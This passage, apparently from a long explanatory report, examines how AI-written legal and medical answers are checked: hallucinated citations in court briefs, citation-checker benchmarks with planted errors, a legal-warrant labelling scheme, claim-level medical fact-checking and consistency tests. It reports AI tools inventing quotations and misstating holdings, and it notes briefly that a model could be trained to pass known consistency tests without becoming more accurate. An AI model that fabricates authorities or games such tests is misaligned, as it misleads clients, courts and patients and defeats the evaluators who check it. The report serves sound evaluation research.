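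A member of the lawyer's staff had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours. He admitted that he had not adequately checked the AI's work. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him, and referred the matter for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

A search for the exact words would have exposed all three quotations but not the misstated holdings. *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, shows how easily a false claim can survive such a search. The court's order records that the defendants found fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and hallucinated legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief of January 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version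 the next day. He had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so a program that looks for quoted words would no longer have flagged the brief.

Someone has to read a case to find out whether it supports a claim. The reader must separate what the court decided from what it reported, such as a losing party's argument, and notice any condition that the claim leaves out.

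### Do research tools solve the problem?

Commercial research tools were supposed to prevent such errors by retrieval. The software searches a database of real law, and a language model then writes an answer from the documents found. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main competitor, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Even when a linked case is real, the model can misdescribe it.

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools on more than 200 legal questions in 2024 and published the results in a journal in 2025. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) summarises the results. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated in about a third of its answers and was accurate in 42%. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in more than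 one in six answers and was accurate in 65%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at about the same rate as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The citation would have passed the first check even though the answer was wrong.

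Both vendors disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it had found a lower rate in internal tests, but a commentator quoted in LLRX complained that the vendors have not published their data. Two reviewers agreed on 85.4% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.77, so careless grading is unlikely to explain rates this high. The results are dated, though, because the researchers finished testing in April 2024, and LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since launched new products, including the one used in *Farris*. That case proves that the newer product can still invent quotations, but a single brief can't show how often it does.

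Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has more recently tested AI-written briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Harvey also found strategic mistakes, which have little to do with citations.

### Planting errors to test a checker

Software can also check the citations in a finished document. Researchers can measure how well this works by planting known errors, a method called error seeding. Farrow and colleagues used it to test medical rubrics, and Liu and colleagues used it for LePhantomCite, their benchmark for citation checkers.

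The researchers collected 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. Lawyers wrote these before ChatGPT existed, so they are unlikely to contain material invented by AI. The researchers split the briefs into passages, selected 1,000 that cite cases, and planted errors in half of them. When they gave a case a false name, they used that name throughout the brief so that a checker could not find the error by comparing mentions. They also added the 300 AI-written descriptions of court holdings whose old labels they had corrected.

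The most successful checker was GPT-5 with search tools. It could look up citations, search judgments and the web, and keep a record of which citations it had confirmed. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an article about the benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports that GPT-5's recall, the share of planted errors it found, varied greatly by type of error.

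| Type of error | How the researchers planted it | Recall of GPT-5 with search tools (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Non-existent citation | Changed the volume, series or page to an implausible value | 100 |
| Mismatched case name | Combined one real case's name with another's citation | 97.1 |
| Wrong page reference | Changed the cited page, for example from 514 to 511 | 18.2 |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 82.6 |
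| Misrepresented content | Changed the meaning of the holding | 84.0 |

Overall recall was 82.8%, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5 without the tools. But a checker that flagged every citation would have a recall of 100%, so recall means little without precision, the share of flags that are correct. GPT-5's precision with tools was only 47.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

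F1 = 2 × 0.476 × 0.828 / (0.476 + 0.828) = 0.605

F1 is close to the ordinary average of precision and recall when the two are similar, and falls towards the lower one when they differ. The checker that flagged everything would score badly because its precision is low.

For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 with tools found 83 and raised about 91 false alarms. Without tools, it found 63 and raised about 84. The tools added 20 correct flags and about 7 false ones.

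In a carefully written brief, a much larger share of the flags would be false than in the benchmark, where about one citation in four contains an error. If the test questions have the same mix, GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the correct citations. In a brief with 100 citations, five of them wrong, it would find four of the errors and raise about 28 false alarms. This estimate is rough because the benchmark counts flagged passages instead of citations. A lawyer might still be willing to check 32 flags to find four errors, since checking all 100 citations would take longer. A court that automatically rejected filings over such flags would reject many sound ones.

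The planted errors also differ from those in real filings. One of the fake citations is to a series of law reports that does not exist, whereas a chatbot usually invents something more plausible. The misquotations keep the original meaning, so they are subtler than the invented sentences in *Farris* but less harmful. And 258 of the 300 AI-written holdings are false, so a checker that tends to call holdings false will score well on them. Liu and colleagues warn that real checking may be harder than their benchmark.

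Length is another obstacle. GPT-5 took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt, often repeating searches that had already failed, and reached the 30-step limit in more than a third of the excerpts. Each excerpt contains about 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 used roughly five steps per citation. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take about 5,000 steps. Length is probably less of a problem now, because GPT-5 is more than a year old and current models can work for much longer.

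### Mistakes in the original briefs

The checker also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made before AI was in use. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as "216 F.3d 659" when the correct volume is 276. Another misquoted a court's jurisdiction "of" all civil proceedings as jurisdiction "over" them.

These slips are harmless, but they show that even this answer key contains errors. Liu and colleagues scored every citation they had not altered as correct, so a checker that rightly flagged the wrong volume of *Vela* would be charged with a false alarm and lose precision. Ten such slips would barely change GPT-5's score, because it raised roughly 300 false alarms. They would matter more for a better checker that raised only 20 or 30.

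### Law behind paywalls

GPT-5 did poorly on page references mainly because lawyers cite the page numbers of the official printed reports, which free databases often leave out. Without these numbers, a checker can confirm that a judgment contains a sentence but not that the sentence is on page 514. A more capable model would have the same difficulty. A wrong page reference usually does little harm, since a reader with the right case can still find the passage, but it counts as much in the F1 score as an invented case.

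Missing judgments cause more serious mistakes. In the benchmark's test set, 129 correct citations, about one in eight, had no match in CourtListener. A checker that treats "not found" as "invented" will wrongly flag these as fabricated. Qwen3.5, a smaller open model, flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 flagged 24.0%, because it more often looked elsewhere or left the question open. By these figures, missing judgments account for about a tenth of GPT-5's false alarms, so better access to judgments alone would not fix its precision.

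US judgments are in the public domain, but reading them can be expensive. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. People who represent themselves rely most on chatbots and are the least likely to have a subscription. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers the courts of every province, and an Ontario tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated access, so an AI agent can't use it for this check.

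### Is the case still good law?

Free databases are weakest on the fourth question. Readers can use CourtListener to confirm that *Humphrey's Executor* exists and see what it says, but the site has no citator to show that the Supreme Court has overruled the case. The Free Law Project is building one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label. Commercial citators require a subscription, and in Hellyer's 2018 comparison they missed or mislabelled a third or more of the negative rulings.

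A model may also miss an overruling even when it has retrieved the judgment that contains it. In the Stanford test, Lexis+ AI described a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support the judgment that had overruled it.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested how well four models could classify a later court's treatment of an earlier case. They used 239 of Hellyer's pairs of cases, leaving out those on which reasonable experts might disagree and those for which they could not obtain the later judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, at 79.1% accuracy, and GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed labels that citators use, at 67.7%.

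The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would be right 65% of the time. That answer, which means that the later court narrowed the earlier case or found that it did not apply, was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs.

For a lawyer, the most important category is cases that a court has overruled, reversed or otherwise deprived of force. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 such cases. A lawyer who relied on it would have taken the other nine for precedents that were weakened but still in force, or for sound ones. Demir and Canbaz propose a score that accounts for the seriousness of a mistake. They rank the five categories from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measure how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Gemini's average error was 0.39, which looks small because most pairs belong to the middle category.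 The average can be this low even though the model missed nine invalidated cases.

Some of the mistakes were debatable. In one case, a bankruptcy court wrote that the rule from *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The model answered that the court had criticised the case, while the label in the key was that the court had declined to follow it. Both descriptions are accurate, since the criticism was the reason for the refusal. The key listed more than one acceptable detailed label for 46 of the 239 pairs, but it did not list "criticised" for this pair. Other mistakes were real errors, as when a court corrected a claimant's exaggerated reading of a precedent, *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model took this for a limit on the precedent itself.

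These results describe older and mostly small models, and newer ones would probably do better. The paper also describes the test inconsistently. In one passage, the models are given only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, and in another they are given the whole judgment. The second version would be considerably harder, so later results are difficult to compare with these. In either version, the researchers told the model which later judgment to read. A working citator first has to find that judgment among all those that mention the earlier case.

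### Does the authority govern this case?

An answer can accurately describe a real legal source that is fully in force but doesn't apply to the case in question. According to ABA Journal, a speaker at a legal technology conference warned that AI tools may offer case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso, or federal law where state law governs.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real and current, and it sets a 30-day limit for appeals in civil cases. But the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer is wrong for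 this person, though it would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

Someone who asked on day 35 would conclude from this answer that they could no longer appeal. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a person who had lost to a private company and was told they had 60 days could miss the real deadline.

Common ways of scoring legal answers would not catch the error. The answer passes a check that the cited source exists, and the source scores highly for relevance. The answer may also pass a comparison of the cited sentence with the rule, because the rule supports the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) says 30 days". But the advice makes a broader claim, that this person has 30 days.

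Taranukhin and Shwartz define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and the legal context k, which includes the place, court, date and stage of the proceedings. The authority must exist, be current, apply in that context, support the claim and have the status that the answer gives it. The last condition excludes an answer that presents a dissenting judge's opinion or an agency's web page as binding law. Only consequential claims need a warrant, meaning those whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does.

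A reviewer gives each pair of claim and authority one of seven labels.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the case meets its conditions | The 60-day rule, cited for an appeal against a federal agency |
| Inferential support | The claim follows through a definition, exception or cross-reference | The same rule, where a definition is needed to show that the opponent is an agency |
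| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | The 30-day rule, cited for "you have 30 days" |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | The 60-day rule, cited for a 30-day deadline against an agency |
| No address | The source is on the topic but silent on the claim | An agency's page about appeals that gives no deadline |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply because of place, date, court, stage or status | A California trial court's order, cited as binding in British Columbia |
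| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none decides the question | A new question on which courts disagree |

Most answer keys lack an "unsettled" label. Such a label would give a model credit for reporting a conflict between courts and reveal when a model presents one side as settled. A lawyer may also argue for a change in the law without failing the test, provided they state the current law accurately, make clear that they are asking for a change, and disclose contrary authority.

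Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which a warrant can fail. The authority may not exist, or it may not support the claim. The answer may exaggerate the authority's status, use law from the wrong jurisdiction, use law from the wrong date, or ignore the stage of the proceedings. The last two failures concern the response as a whole, which may accept a false assumption in the question or give confident advice where the law or the facts are uncertain.

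A model could avoid most of these failures by refusing to answer, so reviewers also record whether it responded appropriately. In the appeal example, a good response corrects the assumption that the deadline is 30 days and cites the 60-day rule. If the user had not named the opponent, a good response would explain that the deadline depends on who the opponent is and ask. Refusing to answer would leave the person without information that the rules clearly provide.

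The evidence for the framework is still limited. In a pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each by hand. One answer applied the default rule and cited a real source, one refused, and one gave only what the law supported. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of claim and authority. Citations that existed and were on topic often did not warrant the claim, but the researchers had designed the questions to produce that result. The pilot shows that the labels can distinguish a real citation from a warranted claim, but it involved no AI output and so does not measure how often models make such errors.

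The obvious objection is the expert time required. The researchers estimate that a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours, or 30 to 60 minutes per question, and they accept that hard questions may take longer. An AI grader could propose labels, but they want an expert to confirm those on which a deadline or someone's liberty depends. They also say that labelling warrants would hardly be worth the effort if it rarely changed which model looked best or what seemed to be wrong with it. Testing this requires answers from real systems, and 20 to 50 questions would be enough for a first attempt.

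### What no citation check finds

These checks all start from the authorities an answer cites, so someone who relies on an answer that passes them all can still lose the case.

Suppose an employee loses her job after reporting an unsafe machine. An AI memo argues that the employer broke her contract, and every case it cites is real, current and relevant. But a statute protecting workers who report hazards gives her a much stronger claim, with a short deadline for filing. The memo's statements about the law are all true. Its mistake is using the weaker legal theory, which a checker will miss if it only goes through the citations one by one.

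The briefs in Harvey's test had similar faults. Hicks reports that models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Searching a database can't reveal these mistakes, because whether a concession is harmful depends on the client's aims and the rest of the case. Hicks concludes that only a lawyer who knows both can catch them.

An omitted authority is easier to define but still hard to find. In the appeal example, the missing rule is in the next paragraph of the source, so anyone who opens it will probably see the rule. More often, the missing rule is in another statute or a later judgment that the answer gives no reason to open. To find it, someone has to research the question again from the facts, without looking at the answer, and then compare the authorities they found with those the answer cites. Taranukhin and Shwartz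 suggest that benchmarks test for omitted sources, which requires experts to list the acceptable authorities in advance.

Experts can miss a relevant law too, as everyone involved in *Kennedy v. Louisiana* missed the federal law of 2006. Checking the citations in the briefs would not have revealed it, because nobody had cited it.

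## How can a medical answer be checked against the evidence?

No text can make a medical claim true the way a statute can make a legal claim true. Trials, reviews and guidelines are only evidence, and they can be wrong. A full check therefore has to establish both whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the evidence is reliable. Most existing tools check only whether the evidence supports the claim.

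### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose a man has intermittent claudication, which means that his calves hurt when he walks because narrowed arteries carry too little blood to his legs. He tells a model that his ankle-brachial index, the ratio of ankle to arm blood pressure, is 0.7. The model replies, "A value below 0.9 means that your leg arteries are narrowed. Take clopidogrel, 75 mg once a day. A review of placebo-controlled trials found that drugs of this type reduce deaths by 24%." Clopidogrel is an antiplatelet drug, which makes blood less likely to clot.

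The checker, usually a language model with a search tool, starts by splitting the answer into claims. This answer contains a threshold (0.9), a dose (75 mg) and a research finding (24% fewer deaths). The instruction to take the drug also implies that clopidogrel suits this man.

Each claim has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "the dose is 75 mg once a day" without the name of the drug, and "antiplatelet drugs reduce deaths by 24%" is too broad if the trials enrolled only people with claudication. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for splitting answers into claims that keeps such qualifiers. The method extracts up to three times as many valid claims from medical answers as earlier methods, which researchers had mostly tested on simpler texts such as biographies.

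The checker then turns each claim into a search query and reads the results. It might find the drug's official label for the dose and a guideline for the threshold. It decides whether these passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it. Contradicted claims are probably false, but a claim without support may be true if the search missed the right document. *Towards Unified Factuality Evaluation for Biomedical QA and Summarization* (Roy and Roy, 2026) counts the two separately. Across four open models, the evidence contradicted 13.4% to 24.7% of claims and failed to support another 23% to 41%.

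Finally, the checker combines the verdicts, most simply as a proportion:

score = supported claims / all claims

If the answer had recommended 750 mg of clopidogrel, it would still score 75%, because three of its four claims would pass. An answer with 32 claims would still score 97% if one of them recommended a lethal dose. The checker could instead reject any answer with an unsupported claim, but then longer answers would be more likely to be rejected by mistake. A checker that wrongly rejects 2.5% of sound claims would reject 56% of 32-claim answers in which every claim is sound (1 − 0.975³²).

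None of these steps detects what the answer leaves out, such as advice to stop smoking. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, could count omissions because they had transcripts of the consultations that a model had summarised. Doctors compared every sentence of 450 notes with the transcripts, and every sentence of the transcripts with the notes. Of the errors they found that could change a patient's care, 84 were invented statements and 286 were omissions. Medical advice has no transcript that shows everything a good answer should contain.

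### A test with planted errors

Farrow and colleagues tried claim-by-claim checking on errors that HealthBench's rubrics had missed. In each of 380 pairs, the rubrics had given the same score to an original answer and a copy with one planted error. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one and judged whether the results supported it. The table shows the types of error that could affect the claudication answer's dose, threshold and cited study.

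| Planted error | Pairs | Error picked out as a claim (%) | Flagged as unsupported, of those picked out (%) | Original text flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong dose | 36 | 88.9 | 93.8 | 55.6 |
| Wrong threshold | 36 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Invented study | 35 | 100 | 100 | 54.3 |
| All 11 types tested | 380 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 55.3 |

The checker therefore found about 78% of the planted errors (0.887 × 0.875), none of which had changed the rubric score. Searching probably helped most in spotting invented studies. When GPT-4.1 had to recognise them from memory, it also labelled 29 of 30 real studies published after 2024 as invented, in one case because "2026 is in the future".

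Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of the flags may have caught real mistakes. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be far lower than 55.3%.

The paper also describes the 55.3% figure in two ways. According to the main text, it is the share of original answers in which the checker flagged claims. With 32 claims per answer, the checker could have flagged only about 2.5% of claims. According to a table caption, however, the figure refers to the specific claim that the researchers later altered. If so, the checker rejected more than half of these claims before they were altered, which would make its success with the altered versions much less impressive. Clinicians could settle the matter by checking a sample of the flagged originals.

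Cost also limits the method. Farrow and colleagues tried MedScore's more careful way of splitting answers into claims, but this produced about 170 per answer, and verifying them all would have exceeded their budget.

### What "supported" means

A score for factual support depends heavily on the source used to check the claims. In the 2025 preprint of *MedScore*, Huang and colleagues checked the same AI rewrites of doctors' replies to patients in three ways. About 63% of the claims passed against a collection of medical texts, 70% against GPT-4o's internal knowledge, and 93% against the doctors' original replies. The last figure is high because the rewrites were based on those replies, and it would have been just as high if the doctors had been wrong. The main text gives no figure for how often physicians agreed with the verdicts, so it is unclear which score is most accurate.

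In September 2026, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) reported in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* that evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the statements GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 made when judging the risk of bias in 97 trials. Risk of bias is the risk that a flaw in a trial's design or conduct has distorted its result. All the trials came from one review of mental health programmes by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. The study did not test AI advice, though Ashoo cites its result as a sign of how much checking such advice needs.

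The models answered a fixed set of questions about each trial and explained their answers. For each answer, software retrieved five passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 decided whether the passages supported the answer. When the researchers merged neighbouring risk categories, GPT-5's overall verdicts on the trials always matched the human reviewers' verdicts, but the passages supported only about 63% of GPT-5's verdicts.

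Some of the unsupported answers were probably correct. Support rose steadily as the software retrieved more passages, from one to three to five, so some evidence may have been in passages the judge never saw. Some questions also allow the answer "no information", and it is hard to find a passage proving that a report does not mention something. But a correct answer can still have a bad justification. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedic examination, although a third of its references, including some in correct answers, were invented or misrepresented their source.

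The best evidence of agreement with physicians comes from *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026). The researchers collected physicians' ratings of 840 AI-written texts, including summaries of X-ray reports and Spanish translations of hospital records. They had instructed a model to put errors of varying severity into most of the texts. Twelve physicians rated the texts from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk), and the researchers counted levels 3 and 4 as unsafe.

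GPT-4o flagged 83.5% of the texts that physicians considered unsafe and passed 86.1% of those they considered safe. Aali and colleagues then trained it on artificial examples, keeping only those where the model that inserted an error and the model that checked it assigned the same severity. The trained version passed more of the safe texts (90.6%) but flagged fewer of the unsafe ones (79.2%). A hospital may prefer the original version, since a missed error can harm a patient, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time.

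On 90 texts that several physicians had rated, GPT-4o matched the majority's ratings about as well as a single physician did, even though the physician had an advantage because their own vote counted towards the majority. But the sample is small, and the task was easier than judging advice, because in five of the six tasks the checker only had to compare a text with its source document. The physicians also agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85 for the four risk levels, far higher than among the physicians who rated whole answers in the NYU study.

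A checker of this kind would pass a faithful summary of an X-ray report even if the radiologist had misread the X-ray.

### When the source is wrong

In 1979, someone checking medical advice claim by claim would have approved milk for an ulcer because textbooks recommended it. Retrieving more passages would only have added support. A checker can reduce the risk of accepting such errors by examining the sources as well as the claims.

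A checker can follow each citation back to the original trial. The claim about 24% fewer deaths might appear in a website, a review article and a guideline that all rely on the same pooled analysis, in which case they count as only one piece of evidence. The original reports show who took part, what the researchers compared and which outcome they measured. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, describes work on using language models to detect medical citations that misrepresent their source. But checking a citation against its source requires the full text, and many trial reports are behind paywalls.

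Trial quality matters too. In the study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed well with the human reviewers about randomisation (kappa 0.70) but poorly about how the trials had measured their outcomes (0.31). It chose exactly the same answer or rating as the reviewers in only 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the type of bias. A model could therefore help to find weak trials, but a person should decide how much weight to give them. If a report describes a well-designed trial, neither a model nor a person can tell from the report that the patients were invented.

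A checker should look up retractions in a database, because models often fail to identify them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access about 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models identified only 12% to 18% of the retractions, and usually gave a wrong or vague reason for those they did identify. They wrongly called a paper retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers based on full texts. A checker should also look up the trials in a review, because the pooled result may still include a retracted trial.

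Most outdated advice is never retracted, so a checker may still find a document that supports, for example, an answer using the CDC's old conversion factor for methadone. The checker has to retrieve the current guideline and reject the older document as a source for present treatment, even if it matches the claim word for word.

A checker should also search for evidence against each claim. Liang and colleagues built their search queries from the model's own answer and explanation, which favours passages with similar wording. This is a reasonable way to find support, but it could miss a trial that reached the opposite conclusion. For the claudication answer, the checker could also search for trials in which antiplatelet drugs made no difference to deaths or caused serious bleeding.

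A model that finds conflicting evidence must also report the conflict. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "no evidence". Its F1 score was 0.74 for "yes", 0.18 for "no evidence", and 0.09 for recognising that studies disagreed. The model also stated that antiplatelet drugs do not significantly reduce deaths in people with claudication. The reference answer gives a risk ratio of 0.76 compared with placebo (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98), which is the source of the 24% in the example. The interval reaches almost to 1, so a search that found only one or two of the smaller trials could easily have seemed to confirm the model's mistake.

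These precautions work only after someone has published the better evidence. In 1979, nobody had published proof that a bacterium causes ulcers. Once the proof was published, a search for contrary evidence could have found it years before most doctors accepted it.

### Tools that look for errors in published papers

A more ambitious approach is to have a model find mistakes in a paper before anyone has reported them. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports an early test by Liu and Shah, who planted one technical error in each of 13 computer science papers. Models found seven of them. The survey describes this as comparable to human experts, but with only 13 papers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 80%.

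*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports "impressive performance" by leading models on real papers with critical errors. It recommends further tests on papers published after a model's training data ends, because otherwise a model might appear to discover an error it had read about during training.

False alarms are the main obstacle in the results so far. Thelwall asked the same three open models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods, and told them not to mention anything they were unsure about. In a healthcare journal, the models reported clear errors in 86%, 94% and 99% of the articles for which they gave a usable answer, which is too many to help a doctor decide which papers to distrust. Thelwall looked at some of the claims from 30 articles and found only two plausible problems, both too complex to confirm.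 The other claims were wrong or concerned trivial slips such as a missing decimal point.

Newer models may do much better, but a test has to penalise indiscriminate warnings to show it. One such test, *FLAWS* (Shah, 2025), contains 713 planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims. A model has to identify the error and say where it is, so calling every paper flawed would not be enough. To measure false alarms, researchers would also need papers that experts had examined closely and found sound.

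### From a group of patients to one patient

Suppose the claudication answer passes every check so far. The threshold and dose are right, the review is sound, and no later trial contradicts it. It would still be unclear whether this man should take clopidogrel.

A risk ratio of 0.76 describes the average effect in the trials. If a man has a 20% chance of dying in the next five years and the ratio applies to him, the drug lowers that chance to 15.2%, so about one in 21 such men avoids death. For a man with a 5% chance, it falls to 3.8%, so about one in 83 benefits. Every man who takes the drug accepts a higher risk of bleeding. The same well-supported claim may therefore justify treating the first man but not the second, and two men with identical risks may still choose differently because one fears a bleed more.

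Software can catch some unsuitable advice. In the test by Farrow and colleagues, the checker flagged 26 of the 27 missed contraindications that it had picked out as claims. If the man had a bleeding ulcer last month, a checker with access to his records could find the warning against clopidogrel on the drug's label.

Other cases have no such warning. An 85-year-old with failing kidneys may differ from everyone in the trials, and a doctor then has to judge whether the result is likely to hold for him. A doctor who knows that a trial excluded such patients still does not know how the drug would affect them. The appeal deadline rule in the legal example specified whom it covered, whereas a trial report describes the people the researchers studied. Applying its result to anyone else is an inference that citations alone cannot confirm.

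## Can an answer be tested without a reference?

Checking an answer against the law or the evidence requires a sound source. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need no reference answer. They compare a model's answers with one another, compare the reports of several judges, or have two models argue opposite sides.

### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a patient asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner, and the model answers yes. Later the patient asks whether the combination is dangerous, and the model again answers yes. These answers contradict each other, so the patient can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing any pharmacology.

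Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, a consistency rule has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If the questions are related by P, their correct answers must be related by Q. A model that breaks this rule has given at least one wrong answer, but the test does not show which one.

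One test used chess, because the best programs play so well that no human can judge their evaluation of a position. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. The program Leela Chess Zero usually gave equivalent boards similar values, but in 0.09% of 200,000 positions the values differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Another test used forecasts, where the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. GPT-4's answers missed this total by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of pairs of forecasts.

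In the third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Hardly anyone would argue that an extra felony should improve a suspect's chance of bail, even if they disagree about who deserves it.

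Similar rules are easy to write for medical and legal advice. Changing a patient's name should not change the diagnosis, and if a patient's kidney function gets worse, the model should not raise the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. If a tester swaps the names of landlord and tenant throughout a lease dispute, the model should reach the same result with the names exchanged.

The rule must be true, though. A patient's age often matters to a diagnosis, and swapping the parties' roles instead of their names can change who has to prove what. The plausible rule that a sicker patient needs more treatment is false, because a patient may be too frail for surgery.

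Test results also depend on what the tester changes. Fluri and colleagues examined a small model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A tester who makes only random changes could easily mistake such a model for a stable one.

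### Seven versions of one exam question

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to medical examinations. They gave 11 models questions from MedQA and two other collections, each in seven versions. One version was the original and another had no answer options. The other five moved the correct option to last place, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options, or replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options".

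| Model | Average accuracy over the versions (%) | Same answer in all seven (%) | Correct in all seven (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma tuned for medicine. The tuning raised its average accuracy but made its answers less consistent.

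These figures probably exaggerate how inconsistent the larger models are. When a model changed its answer on only one version of a question, that version usually had no options, asked for the wrong options, or included "None of the provided options". Those versions are harder than the original, so failing them shows less inconsistency than changing an answer because the options are labelled with Roman numerals. The models also had a limit on how long they could reason, and newer models are likely to do better.

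A consistency test can still detect a shortcut that raises a model's accuracy. When Cocchieri and colleagues showed models only the options, without the question, three of the larger models still picked the correct one about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But their choices seldom stayed the same across the versions, which suggests that they were using clues in the wording instead of medical knowledge.

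### Consistent and wrong

GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all seven versions for 62.8% of the questions, but all seven were correct for only 58.0%. On at least 4.8% of the questions, it repeated an answer that didn't match the key. For MedQA alone, the gap is 2.3 points, or about 29 questions. Physicians had judged about 94 MedQA questions unfit for use, so some of these mismatches may be errors in the key, which the consistency test can't distinguish from errors by the model.

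A model that has learned a false belief will usually express it consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models often chose the same wrong option in a small comparison on difficult science questions. Both gave these shared wrong answers consistently, with average self-agreement of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude.

The FTC example shows that such an error can escape detection completely. A model that has not learned of *Trump v. Slaughter* will answer that the President needs cause to dismiss a commissioner and that a dismissal without cause is unlawful, whichever commissioner the question names. These answers are consistent with each other, but all have been wrong since 29 June 2026. A model that has partly learned the ruling might give contradictory answers and so look worse, although it is right more often.

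Passing one consistency test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Large inconsistencies between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer could train a model to pass a known set of consistency tests without making its advice any more accurate.

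### Agreement between judges

Several people who examine a case separately can correct one another's mistakes. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) combined the opinions of ten diagnosticians on each of 1,333 cases. The combined diagnosis was substantially more accurate than a single diagnostician's.

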